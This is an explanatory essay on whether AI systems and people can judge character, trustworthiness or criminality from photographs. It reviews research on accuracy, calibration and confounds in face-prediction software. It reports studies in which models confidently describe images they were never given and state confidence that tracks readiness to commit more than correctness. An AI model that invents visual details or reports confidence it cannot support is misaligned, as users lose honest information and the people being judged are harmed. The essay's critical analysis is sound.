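# How confidently AI systems should voice judgments about people from appearance that cannot be checked

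## Which judgments from appearance can be checked

An appearance judgment is a claim about a person that is based on how they look in an image or video and goes beyond what is plainly visible there. People often make such judgments about strangers, and they now also ask vision-language models for them. These are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Suppose a landlord receives an application for a flat, uploads a photograph of the applicant to an AI assistant and asks whether she looks trustworthy. Neither knows anything else about her, and she is not there to speak for herself, so the landlord cannot check the assistant's answer before deciding.

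Landlords have sources of information other than a photograph. *Tenant Application Screening*, from RICS, the professional body for surveyors, lists credit scores, previous rental history and criminal backgrounds among the data that AI screening tools analyse. These records may contain errors, but a landlord can look them up and an applicant can dispute them. A photograph contains none of this information. The assistant's answer about a tenant should therefore depend first on what, if anything, would show it to be right or wrong.

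### How a model gets from a photograph to a sentence

The model begins by dividing the photograph into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. It converts each square into a vector, a long list of numbers. A neural network then revises every vector in the light of the others, so that the vector for one corner of the mouth comes to carry information about the whole face. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls the results visual tokens. A language model takes them in together with the landlord's question and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It draws one, adds it to the text and computes again. If v stands for the visual tokens and q for the question, the probability of a reply consisting of the words t₁ to tₙ is

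p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q).

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, compare the draw of each word to a weighted lottery. The formula for an answer's probability has a factor for how likely each word is, given the earlier words, the question and the image, but no factor for whether the image contains enough information to answer the question. People have often written that somebody looks dependable or shifty, so a model trained on their writing can produce a fluent sentence of this kind for almost any face.

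AI systems can even give confident descriptions of images they have not been shown. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put questions about images to the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but left out the images. On average across 20 subject areas, every model described visual details of the missing image more than 60% of the time without expressing uncertainty. Some descriptions included specific licence plates. Newer versions of a model sometimes did this more often than older ones, and the researchers could not tell the invented descriptions from real ones by reading them.

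Even when a model is given an image, it weighs the image against what it already expects. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) measured this in eleven open models, using pictures that contradicted the models' expectations. Blurring the picture made the models rely on it less, whether the expectation was weak or strong, and the object that contradicted the expectation mattered more than any other part of the picture. A portrait of a tenant contains no object that could contradict an expectation about her honesty. A model asked about her character therefore probably relies mostly on what it expects of people who look like her, though the experiments did not test this.

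The explanations that come with such answers are no better evidence. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which models had to match photographs of people to occupations from a list that included "criminal", and give a reason. In one reply, a model chose engineer on the grounds that the person was smiling and so seemed approachable. In another, a model chose musician for someone with dreadlocks and an open mouth.

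### What would settle the answer

The criterion of a judgment is the record, self-report or observed behaviour that counts as the truth when somebody scores the judgment. The assistant could make many claims about the tenant, and their criteria would differ.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | She wears glasses | The photograph |
| Estimate with a record behind it | She is about 35 | Her date of birth |
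| Hidden fact | She is a nurse; she has diabetes | An employer; a medical test |
| Fact she alone can report | She is gay; she believes in God; she felt nervous | Her own word |
| Disposition | She is honest | Her conduct over many occasions |
| Prediction | She will stop paying rent | Her payments, once she has moved in |
| Claim with no agreed criterion | She has a criminal face | Nothing that people agree on |

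Age is the most tractable of the claims that go beyond description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces. On one collection of visa photographs, the average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in the agency's 2024 report. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, achieved an average error of 2.94 years on about 283,000 photographs from India's national identity system, compared with 4.16 to 5.14 years for three general-purpose vision-language models. Individual estimates can still be far off. On a public collection of celebrity photographs, a version of the same system estimated the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's age as 45 when he was 95.

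Even for age, the criterion can be wrong. The Indian software is meant to catch people who give a false date of birth, but the researchers had only declared dates to score it against. The figure of 2.94 years is therefore the average difference between estimated and declared age, and a correct estimate counted as an error if the person had lied.

Hidden facts such as illness sometimes leave traces in a face. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the psychologist Alexander Todorov describes a Swedish experiment in which raters saw photographs of the same people when rested and when short of sleep. They rated the sleep-deprived faces as less attractive and less intelligent. The experimenters knew who had slept, so they could check the ratings against that fact, and the ratings did reflect a real difference. Todorov grants that tired people temporarily perform worse, but he calls it "an inferential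 leap" to conclude anything about a person's general intelligence.

No employer or clinic can confirm the tenant's sexual orientation, her religious belief or her feelings when someone took the picture, so researchers mostly have to ask the person. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* mentions several substitutes for asking about feelings. A person can pose an assigned emotion, re-enact a remembered one, or look at pictures that the experimenter has chosen for their effect. Posing gives the experimenter a definite right answer, but the person may not have felt the emotion.

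Honesty is even harder to check, because it is a tendency that shows over many occasions and no single document records it. The psychologist David Funder argues that there is a truth about a person's traits and that researchers should approximate it with as many criteria as they can gather. These include agreement between the person's own account and other people's, agreement among those other people, and success in predicting behaviour. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* adopts this view as its "realistic" approach.

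Agreement among strangers who have seen only a photograph is weaker evidence, since they may all share one mistaken impression. Psychologists call such agreement consensus and distinguish it from accuracy, which is the match between impressions and the criterion. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which presents a model for inferring "apparent personality" from faces, states that the predicted traits reflect viewers' impressions and not the person's actual personality. A model that does well at that task has learned how people react to a face. The landlord's question, "does she look trustworthy?", has a similar ambiguity. If it is about how she appears to others, a survey of viewers would settle it, but the landlord presumably wants to know whether to trust her.

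Predictions can be checked later. If the tenant gets the flat, it will become clear whether she stops paying rent. But a landlord who turns her away on the assistant's advice never learns whether the advice was wrong.

"She has a criminal face" cannot be checked, because it has no agreed meaning. The speaker might mean that she has a conviction, that the police once arrested her, that she has committed crimes nobody discovered, or merely that she resembles a film villain. One of these can be true without the others. For example, Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* points out that an arrest record does not indicate whether the person committed a crime. There is also no rule for deciding whether a woman with a fraud conviction and an unremarkable face has a criminal face.

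The phrase is a leftover of physiognomy, the doctrine that character shows in the face. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the idea to Babylonian omens. Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Swiss pastor, made it popular in the eighteenth century. The captain of the *Beagle*, who admired Lavater, almost refused Charles Darwin a place on the voyage because of Darwin's nose. According to an article from McGill University, Cesare Lombroso, the founder of criminal anthropology, held that the faces of future criminals show traits of primitive ancestors. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) write in *Social Attributions from Faces* that twentieth-century science discarded these ideas "for good reasons", though they credit Lavater with correctly observing that faces influence everyone daily, whether people notice it or not.

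### Three kinds of unverifiability

A judgment is unverifiable when the people in the conversation cannot check it. They might be unable to check it for three reasons, and the remedy for one does not help with another.

A judgment may be uncheckable for practical reasons, when the facts exist and an ordinary procedure would establish them but nobody present can carry it out. The tenant's occupation is a clear case, since a call to her employer would settle it but an assistant working from a photograph cannot make that call. Whether she will pay her rent is a borderline case, because that fact does not exist yet and the landlord can learn it only by taking the risk of renting to her.

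Other judgments depend on the person's own word. A clear example is whether the tenant believes in God. People who know her can report what she does on Sundays, but if they disagree with her about her belief, her account is the one that counts. Personality is a borderline case, because people's own descriptions of how outgoing they are carry weight, but their friends know something about it too. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* used the average of self-ratings and ratings by people close to the person as its criterion, on the grounds that close others' reports predict things about a person that self-reports miss.

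A judgment is conceptually unverifiable if it could not be checked even with every fact available. The claim that someone has a criminal face is a clear example. A complete file on the tenant's life would not settle it, because the speaker has not specified what the file would have to show. "Trustworthy" is a borderline case. The landlord's question could concern secrets, money or the care of a flat, and people would disagree about how many lapses are too many. If the landlord means that the tenant paid her last three landlords on time, the judgment can be checked in principle and the obstacle is practical. The landlord could then ask for references and would not need the photograph.

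Researchers may be able to test a judgment that nobody can check in a conversation, because they can study people for whom they already know the answer. Todorov and colleagues describe a study in which Olivola and co-workers showed people photographs of two rival candidates in a US election and asked which one was the Republican. Viewers could not check their guesses from the photographs alone, but the researchers could score every guess because the candidates' parties were on record. The average judge did slightly better than chance. Researchers could test judgments about tenants in the same way. They would choose several thousand tenants whose payment histories they hold, show a model only the photographs, and count how often it was right.

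Such a count gives a success rate for one kind of judgment from one kind of photograph. The landlord cannot learn from it whether the judgment about this applicant is correct. Errors in the measure used to check judgments also affect a study's results. If a study relies on self-reports of sexual orientation, it will count a correct guess about someone who conceals theirs as a mistake. Research also cannot remove a conceptual problem, because researchers who score "criminal faces" by convictions have tested a claim about convictions.

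### Credence, stated confidence and the decision to speak

A credence is the probability that a judge gives to a claim, whether or not the judge states it. The landlord might be nearly certain that the tenant is over 25 and only slightly inclined to think her honest. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They distinguish three ways researchers try to measure them. Researchers can ask the model for a number, repeat a question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer, or present a statement and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "true". None of these methods measures how much evidence supports the judgment. If a model calls the tenant trustworthy in 95 runs out of 100, its answer is stable, but it would also be stable if the model were repeating a stereotype.

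Stated confidence is the certainty that a speaker or model expresses, in words or numbers. It may not match what is going on inside the speaker or model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined three families of small open models and found one direction in their internal activity that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, and another that tracked how confident it would say it was. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular). Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so it can be measured only if someone can count the right answers.

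After forming a judgment, an assistant still has to decide whether and how to voice it. An assistant that is 60% confident the tenant is reliable could give the landlord that number, write "she looks reliable", or not mention her reliability. The landlord would probably act differently in each case, although the assistant's confidence is the same. Writing "she looks reliable" is the riskiest option, because it includes no number and the landlord may take it as near certainty. Models do make such judgments. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji report in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* that GPT-4o reliably judged competence and trustworthiness from faces.

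A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answers again and either committed to them, which meant sending them to a fictitious user, or replied "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, both in four models that answered directly and in four that reasoned at length first. Kumaran could measure the gap because all the questions had known answers. When the landlord's assistant says it is 90% sure that the tenant is trustworthy, there is no known answer to check against, so nobody in the conversation could notice if the figure reflected only the assistant's readiness to commit.

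## How accurate people are when they judge strangers by their faces

Psychologists have tested many judgments about strangers by scoring them against a known answer, as Olivola and his co-workers did with guesses about politicians' parties. According to *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, research on accuracy was fairly active from the 1930s to about 1955, then slowed until it revived in the mid-1980s.

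The experiments measure both consensus, which is how much people agree about a face, and accuracy, which is how often they are right. People easily confuse the two. A landlord who asks three friends about a photograph and gets the same answer from each will feel that the answer has been confirmed.

### How an accuracy study works

*Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical procedure for measuring this accuracy. Researchers photograph a group of people, the targets, against a plain background, usually with a neutral expression. The targets also fill in a personality questionnaire, and their scores are the standard for accuracy. A separate group, the perceivers, sees only the photographs and rates each target on the same traits. The researchers then correlate the ratings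 with the scores across all the targets. The correlation, r, is 0 if ratings and scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. Perceivers who rate everybody two points too high can still reach 1, because r measures only how well they tell the targets apart.

To measure consensus, researchers compare the perceivers' ratings with each other. Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, had fifty undergraduates rate the faces of students at another university. The ratings of any two perceivers correlated at only .20 on average. The average of all fifty was nonetheless very stable, because individual quirks cancel out when many people's ratings go into one figure. If r̄ is the average correlation between two perceivers and k is the number of perceivers, the reliability of their average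 rating is

k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

With k = 50 and r̄ = .20, this comes to .93, close to the .92 the researchers calculated from their data. Another fifty people would rank the faces in nearly the same order.

This explains why psychologists describe the same kind of data in opposite ways. Rule and colleagues call agreement between viewers high, while Jaeger and colleagues call it low, citing research in which the target's appearance accounted for only 10–25% of the variation in trait ratings. A crowd's average impression of a face is much more predictable than one viewer's impression. Agreement also depends on the trait. According to *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, viewers mostly share impressions of age, gender, health and attractiveness, but impressions of trustworthiness, competence and friendliness depend about equally on the face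 and on each viewer's response to it.

How much viewers agree with each other limits how accurate they can be individually. If two viewers' ratings correlate at .20 on average, then in a large group the average viewer's ratings cannot correlate with any criterion at more than about √.20, or .45. Higher agreement raises this limit but does not guarantee any accuracy.

### What has to happen for a judgment to be right

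The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. The perceiver cannot see a trait such as extraversion directly and has to infer it from cues, for example a smile, a posture or a style of dress. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the trait, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with the perceiver's judgment. In the simplest case, where the cues are uncorrelated with each other and nothing else connects trait and judgment, the accuracy of the judgment is the sum of the products:

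r = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ,

where v is a cue's validity and u its utilisation. Suppose that smiling correlates .3 with extraversion and that perceivers' ratings correlate .5 with smiling. The smile then adds .15 to their accuracy. A wide jaw that has no relation to extraversion adds nothing, however strongly it sways the perceivers. If it sways all of them in the same direction, it still raises consensus.

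David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which he summarises in *Accurate Personality Judgment*, divides the process further into four steps. A judgment is accurate only if the person does or shows something relevant to the trait, the information is available to the judge, the judge detects it, and the judge uses it correctly. A tenant's habit of paying bills on the day they arrive is relevant to her reliability, but a portrait does not show it. Lie detection seems to fail at the last step. Rule and colleagues report from earlier reviews that people are only moderately better than chance at spotting lies, mainly because they attend to misleading cues and ignore revealing ones.

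Funder's model also implies that accuracy will vary. According to W. W. Norton's summary for students, it depends on how good the judge is, how easy the target is to read, how visible the trait is, and the amount and quality of the information available. A photograph of a face provides very little information. Jaeger and colleagues consider it plausible that a face contains no relevant cues to personality, or that people rely on the wrong ones. If people merely use the wrong cues, software trained on faces might still find the right ones, but no judge can succeed if the face contains none.

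### Trustworthiness

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses. In the first, the correlation across faces between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were was .14. In the second, perceivers did better than chance, with an effect size of .27. Both results were statistically significant, but the researchers concluded that such modest accuracy is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

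It is easier to picture a correlation of .14 as a choice between two people. Suppose a landlord has two applicants, drawn at random, and picks the one who looks more trustworthy. If looks and actual trustworthiness jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, the probability that the landlord has picked the more trustworthy applicant is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

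with the arcsine in radians. The difference between two random people in looks and their difference in trustworthiness have the same correlation r as the original scores, and the formula gives the probability that both differences point the same way. It yields 50% for r = 0 and 100% for r = 1. For r = .14 the arcsine is about .1405, so P is about 54%. Over a hundred such choices the landlord would make about four more correct picks than by tossing a coin.

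The assumption of normality is only roughly true here because some criteria, such as a criminal conviction, have just two values. A single landlord may also do worse than 54%, because researchers often average many perceivers' ratings before correlating them with the criterion. The effect of .27 does not belong in the formula because it compares perceivers with chance and is not a correlation across faces. In that analysis, perceivers judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty, criminality or whether someone returned money in economic games, and a landlord cares mostly about honesty and money.

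Some of the accuracy that studies report may come from how people were photographed. Earlier researchers had found that people rated America's most wanted criminals as less trustworthy than winners of honours such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Rule and colleagues suspected that the mug shots were responsible. They showed one group of students the arrest photographs of 38 minor celebrities and another group ordinary media portraits of the same men. Both groups also saw portraits of Nobel laureates, mixed in with the others. Two further experiments used no mug shots and compared offenders with others from the same profession. The students rated everyone's trustworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

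| Offenders | Comparison group | Offenders' mean rating | Comparison group's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested celebrities, mug shots | Nobel Peace Prize laureates | 3.13 | 4.23 |
| The same celebrities, media portraits | The same laureates | 4.02 | 3.96 |
| Executives with fraud convictions | Other executives of equal rank | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| Soldiers with war crimes convictions | Holders of the Purple Heart | 4.01 | 4.12 |

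Only the mug shots produced a significant difference. The same photographs of the laureates also looked more trustworthy beside mug shots than beside portraits. Participants agreed with one another to a significant degree in every experiment. The criteria for trustworthiness are open to criticism. Some of the other executives may have committed frauds that nobody discovered, as the researchers admit, and the US army awards the Purple Heart for being wounded or killed, which has little to do with trustworthiness.

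In a fourth experiment, researchers observed dishonesty directly. They photographed 46 students and later left each of them alone for five minutes with a test and a kitchen timer, promising $100 for the best result. An experimenter watching through a one-way mirror saw 26 students cheat by working after the timer rang. Fifty other people then rated the photographs but could not tell who had cheated. The correlation between looking trustworthy and cheating was .06, well within chance. Students who cheated for longer tended to deny more firmly that they had ever cheated on a test. That correlation was weak and not quite significant, but it suggests why self-reports are a poor measure of honesty. In a fifth experiment, brain scans showed that activity in viewers' amygdala, a region involved in evaluating other people, varied with how trustworthy the students looked but was unrelated to their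 cheating.

The trust game is another way to get a behavioural criterion. One player can keep a sum of money or send it to a second player. The experimenters multiply whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to give back. Several research groups had concluded that people who predict from a face alone whether a player will give money back are right about 55% of the time, which is close to the 54% from the meta-analysis. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, point out that many of those studies shared the same photographs. Some used faces chosen because earlier participants had judged them most accurately.

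Two experiments in Zurich tested whether students could judge strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. First, 31 students played a trust game in which they stated how much of 30 Swiss francs they would return to another player. Their average over five rounds served as the measure of their trustworthiness. Another 131 students then saw their faces, some slightly altered by software, and decided whether to send each person 10 francs. One round, drawn at random, determined their pay. In the second experiment, 266 students earned money for correctly predicting how the people in the photographs had behaved. Both the decisions and the predictions were unrelated to what those people had actually done, whether the pictures showed hair and earrings or only the face.

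Foo and colleagues' average of .14 is therefore probably not an underestimate. Jaeger and colleagues (2024) noted that a third of the effects in a recent meta-analysis of trustworthiness came from the same three sets of photographs, so the studies are not fully independent. Sutherland and Young (2022), one of whom worked on the meta-analysis, describe the accuracy of trait impressions from faces as "at best only limited" and their everyday use as problematic. In a review of where first impressions come from, Over and Cook call them "rarely accurate".

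### Extraversion and the other Big Five traits

Extraversion is the personality trait most likely to show in the face, if any does. People usually judge it better than other traits after a brief meeting, and most published studies of facial photographs have found some accuracy for it. But many of these studies had fewer than fifty judges or fewer than fifty people being judged. Jaeger and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments to settle the question by using larger groups and rewarding correct judgments. They also measured accuracy awareness, which is whether judges are more confident when they are more accurate. A judge who is usually wrong could still use first impressions well by knowing which ones to trust.

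In their first study, 223 students at a Dutch university judged photographs of 140 women, all students in Germany, who looked into the camera with a neutral expression. Each rater saw 20 of the women and rated them from 1 to 5 on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). After each rating, they stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers measured accuracy against the women's own answers to a 44-item questionnaire. They offered a €50 voucher for the most accurate ratings and another for the best match between confidence and accuracy.

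The perceivers showed no accuracy on any of the five traits. When one woman described herself as a full point higher on a trait than another, perceivers rated her an average of 0.011 points higher, which was indistinguishable from zero. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.068 points, so it would probably have detected even a weak relation. Ratings averaged across all perceivers were no more accurate, and their correlations with the women's own scores ranged from −.08 for extraversion to .09 for conscientiousness.

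The perceivers were still fairly confident, averaging 6.3 out of 9. Their ratings were no more accurate when they felt more confident, and the more confident perceivers were no more accurate than the others. For extraversion and agreeableness, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy, though this could have been due to chance.

The second study used a simpler task. The researchers showed 423 American online workers pairs of faces and asked which person was more extraverted. They drew 1,260 pairs from photographs of 280 men and women, and each worker judged 90 of them. For every pair, the worker received ten coins and could keep them or bet them on the answer, doubling them if it was right and losing them if it was wrong. At the end, the workers estimated what percentage of their answers had been right, after a reminder that guessing would get about half right. Three bonuses of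 $25 rewarded accuracy, successful betting and a correct estimate.

The workers chose correctly 51.1% of the time. They expected to be right 63% of the time, and 84% of them overestimated their score. They were no more likely to bet when they were right than when they were wrong. They also did no better on pairs whose extraversion scores were far apart, which should have been easier if the trait showed in the face.

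Whether 51.1% differs from chance depends on the statistical method. By the conventional test, the difference is barely significant (p = .049). The researchers also computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured pure chance by 28 to 1. The results are compatible because the Bayes factor compares exact chance with a hypothesis that also allows for much larger effects, and 51.1% is close to chance. People may do slightly better than chance, but even the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 53% correct answers.

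Workers who bet on some pairs but not others finished with 912.6 coins on average, significantly more than the 900 they could expect from random betting. Their slight advantage in accuracy explains most of this gain, so it is little evidence that they could tell which of their answers were right. A person who is right 51.1% of the time gains 0.22 coins per bet on average, so someone who bets on about half of the 90 pairs ends up roughly ten or eleven coins ahead without any idea which answers are right.

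The experiments were limited to photographs of students in Germany, judged by people from two Western countries. They also measured personality only by self-report, and people may describe themselves as they wish to be. The researchers doubt that this explains their result, because they also found no accuracy for openness and extraversion, where flattering answers should matter less. Studies that added reports from acquaintances have had equally inconsistent results.

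### Evidence for a real signal

The best evidence that people can judge strangers accurately comes from photographs that show more than a neutral face. In *Personality judgments based on physical appearance*, Naumann, Vazire and colleagues (2009) showed viewers full-body photographs and compared their judgments with combined reports from the people pictured and their peers. When the pose was fixed and the expression neutral, viewers were accurate about extraversion, self-esteem and religiosity. The correlation for extraversion was .29, which by the arcsine formula means picking the more extraverted of two people about 59% of the time. When the people pictured could stand and smile as they liked, viewers were accurate about almost all of the ten traits.

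A lens model analysis found useful information in both clothing style and expressive cues such as posture and facial expression. People choose their clothes, and an outgoing person may well choose differently from a shy one. The finding therefore supports judgments from overall appearance more than judgments from facial features. It also depends on people having posed freely in clothes they chose. A holiday picture may retain this information, but a passport photograph removes most of it.

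Some results for neutral faces are positive, including one from the same experiment in which nobody could identify the cheats. Perceivers' average ratings of those students' extraversion correlated .30 with the students' own ratings. Their average ratings of intelligence correlated .28 with test scores, just short of statistical significance. Individual perceivers were less accurate, with a typical correlation of about .16 for extraversion. But the calculation included only 45 students, so a correlation of .30 is compatible with true values from almost zero to about .55. Jaeger's results, from 140 women and 1,260 pairs, are stronger evidence.

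Other researchers blend photographs of people who score high on a trait into one composite face and photographs of low scorers into another, then ask perceivers which composite has more of the trait. Every such study that Jaeger and colleagues could identify found accuracy for agreeableness, and none found it for openness. But a composite often represents only a few people, and showing two composites side by side draws attention to differences that people wouldn't notice on the street.

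Small studies can produce such a patchwork of results even when there is no real signal. Researchers who test five traits separately for men and women run ten tests, and one may well succeed by luck. Journals are also more likely to publish the successes. But a small study can also easily miss a weak signal that does exist.

Anyone who believes that faces carry a weak signal of character also needs to explain how it gets there. One proposal is that hormones such as testosterone might shape both face and character. Some studies reported that people whose faces were wide for their length were more aggressive or less trustworthy, but many of these links disappeared in larger samples. Another proposal is that people avoid someone who looks unfriendly, and he becomes unfriendly as a result. If so, unrelated people who closely resemble each other should have similar personalities, but studies of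 such lookalikes found little sign of this.

Some also argue that natural selection might have favoured the ability to recognise trustworthy strangers because it would be so useful. Critics reply that a visible mark of honesty would be just as useful to cheats. Anyone who had the mark and behaved selfishly would benefit from other people's trust while giving nothing in return, and the mark would soon stop being a reliable sign of honesty.

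People judge strangers better when they can watch or talk to them. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined experiments in which strangers talked briefly and then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The players predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance. There is also some evidence that people can sense how accurate their judgments are. In a study that Jaeger and colleagues describe, people watched one-minute videos of mock interviews, and those with moderate confidence in a judgment were more accurate than those with low confidence, though the effect was clearly significant in only one of two experiments.

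Impressions from a photograph may not last once people meet. In *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), nearly 700 Australian students rated each other after three-minute speed dates, while separate raters saw only their photographs. The photograph ratings explained 11% of the variation in how attractive people seemed in person and 9% for athleticism. The figure was only 1% for intelligence, and for extraversion it was 3% among women and not significant among men. Ratings of kindness from photographs did not reliably predict ratings in person. The researchers did not measure anyone's true personality, but if faces revealed character well, the two groups of raters should have agreed more.

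The Forecasting Impression Accuracy Team's *Stage 1 Registered Report* (2026) describes a larger test, now under way, that is planned to collect about 175,000 judgments of 214 Dutch adults from neutral and smiling portraits, full-body photographs, sound recordings and video. Because the same people will appear in every format, the team can measure how much each kind of information adds. The team will also ask raters to predict their own accuracy, and will compare the results with what researchers in the field expect.

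### Why people agree when they are wrong

The leading explanation for why people agree on inaccurate judgments of faces is overgeneralisation. People are good at noticing important cues in faces, but they respond the same way to features that merely resemble those cues. A smile usually signals friendliness at that moment. Somebody whose mouth turns up at the corners when relaxed seems to be smiling slightly, so viewers think she is a warm person. Somebody with low, heavy brows looks slightly angry and seems less trustworthy. *The Evolution of Aesthetic Medicine* describes similar effects for adults whose features resemble a baby's and for strangers who resemble somebody the viewer knows.

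Viewers rely heavily on the shape of the mouth, although it is unrelated to personality (in the lens model, it has high utilisation and no validity). Most viewers have learned what a smile looks like, so they misjudge the same faces in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues cite several experiments in which viewers relied on such resemblances. Their own results also fit this account, since overgeneralisation requires no link between face and personality.

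Culture may also explain why people form similar impressions of the same face. *The cultural learning account of first impressions* proposes that people learn to associate faces with traits through the same general processes they use to learn other associations. People who grow up with the same stories and images would then share the same impressions, whether or not these are true. A competing view holds that some impressions are innate, but under either theory people could agree without being accurate.

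People can be confident in their impressions of strangers without a record of being right. In surveys that Jaeger and colleagues cite, 69% of American and 47% of Japanese respondents thought they could tell from a face how kind a person is. In other surveys, about half of the Dutch students and American online workers believed they could learn something about a stranger's personality from a passport photograph. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* reports that people who trust their intuition more tend to hold such beliefs more strongly and to be more confident in their judgments of particular faces. Everyday experience does little to correct these beliefs. A landlord, for example, never learns whether a rejected tenant would have paid.

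### Reading emotions from faces

Overgeneralisation assumes that real expressions reveal something about feelings, but how much they reveal is disputed. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on how reliably people make the expected face when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and whether they make it only then. People scowled in anger more often than chance would predict, but on average only about 30% of the time. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A scowl in a photograph is therefore weak evidence of anger, and a calm face does not rule it out.

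Other researchers have defended a closer link between expressions and emotions. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to classify sixteen facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations across the world. But they did not know what the people in the videos felt. The same year, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols concluded from a meta-analysis that people who feel an emotion seldom show the expected expression. Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy replied in 2023 that emotions and the predicted expressions do reliably occur together.

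Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a strong link between expression and emotion. An expression can accompany an emotion more often than chance would predict and still be absent in most cases. Even a weak link matters to a theory of emotion, but judging whether the woman in one photograph was nervous requires a much stronger one. The photograph also shows only an instant of her face, usually without what came before it, and she may have been smiling because the photographer asked her to.

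## What face-prediction algorithms detected

Since 2016, several research groups have reported that software can find cues in faces that people miss. They trained programs to tell criminals from other men, gay people from straight people, and conservatives from liberals, and some of the programs scored far higher than human judges. But a photograph also shows how people present themselves, for example with make-up or glasses, and carries traces of how it was taken, stored and published. Most of the dispute about these studies is over whether the programs used the face itself, self-presentation or those traces.

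### How a program can score well without reading the face

Researchers usually build such a program in two steps. First, a neural network trained to recognise individuals turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a face descriptor. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. Then the researchers look for a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for one group and low for the other. They choose the weights using some of the photographs and test them on the rest, a procedure called cross-validation. This exposes overfitting, which happens when the weights fit chance features of the faces used to choose them.

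Cross-validation does not expose a confound, something in the image that correlates with the attribute and lets a program score well without using the face. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, imagine a collection of photographs in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A program could label them all correctly by hat color. It would also pass a test on photographs from the collection that it had never seen, because the hats follow the same pattern in those, but it would be useless outside the collection.

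Even an imperfect confound raises the score. Suppose a program sees one person from each of two groups and has to say who belongs to which. A share a of the first group wears glasses, and a share b of the second. If only one of the two people wears glasses, the program assigns that person to the first group, and otherwise it guesses. The probability that it is right is

P = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2.

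In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) found that 20% of the gay women and 4% of the straight women in a set of dating photographs wore glasses. Given one woman from each group, a program using only glasses could correctly pick out the gay woman 58% of the time. It would always be right if a cue appeared on everyone in one group and no one in the other. A program that combines several weak cues can do much better than one that uses any single cue.

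### Criminality

*Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) tested four types of program on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. The researchers labelled 730 of the men as criminals. Police had published 330 of these men's photographs in appeals for wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400. The remaining 1,126 photographs came from the internet and showed men in many occupations, from waiters and lorry drivers to lawyers and professors. The best type of program classified 89.51% of the men correctly. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

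To guard against error, Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face, converted them to grey and evened out the brightness. To check for overfitting, they assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained the programs, and accuracy fell to 48%. They also added visible noise to the pictures to mask any traces of particular cameras, and the best program still scored 76.88%.

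Neither check rules out a confound. Randomizing the labels breaks their link to the source of each photograph as well as to the face, so a program that had only learned to tell police photographs from web photographs would also fail with random labels. Noise can hide the traces of a camera but leaves a smile visible. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any consistent difference between the police and web photographs coincided perfectly with the labels.

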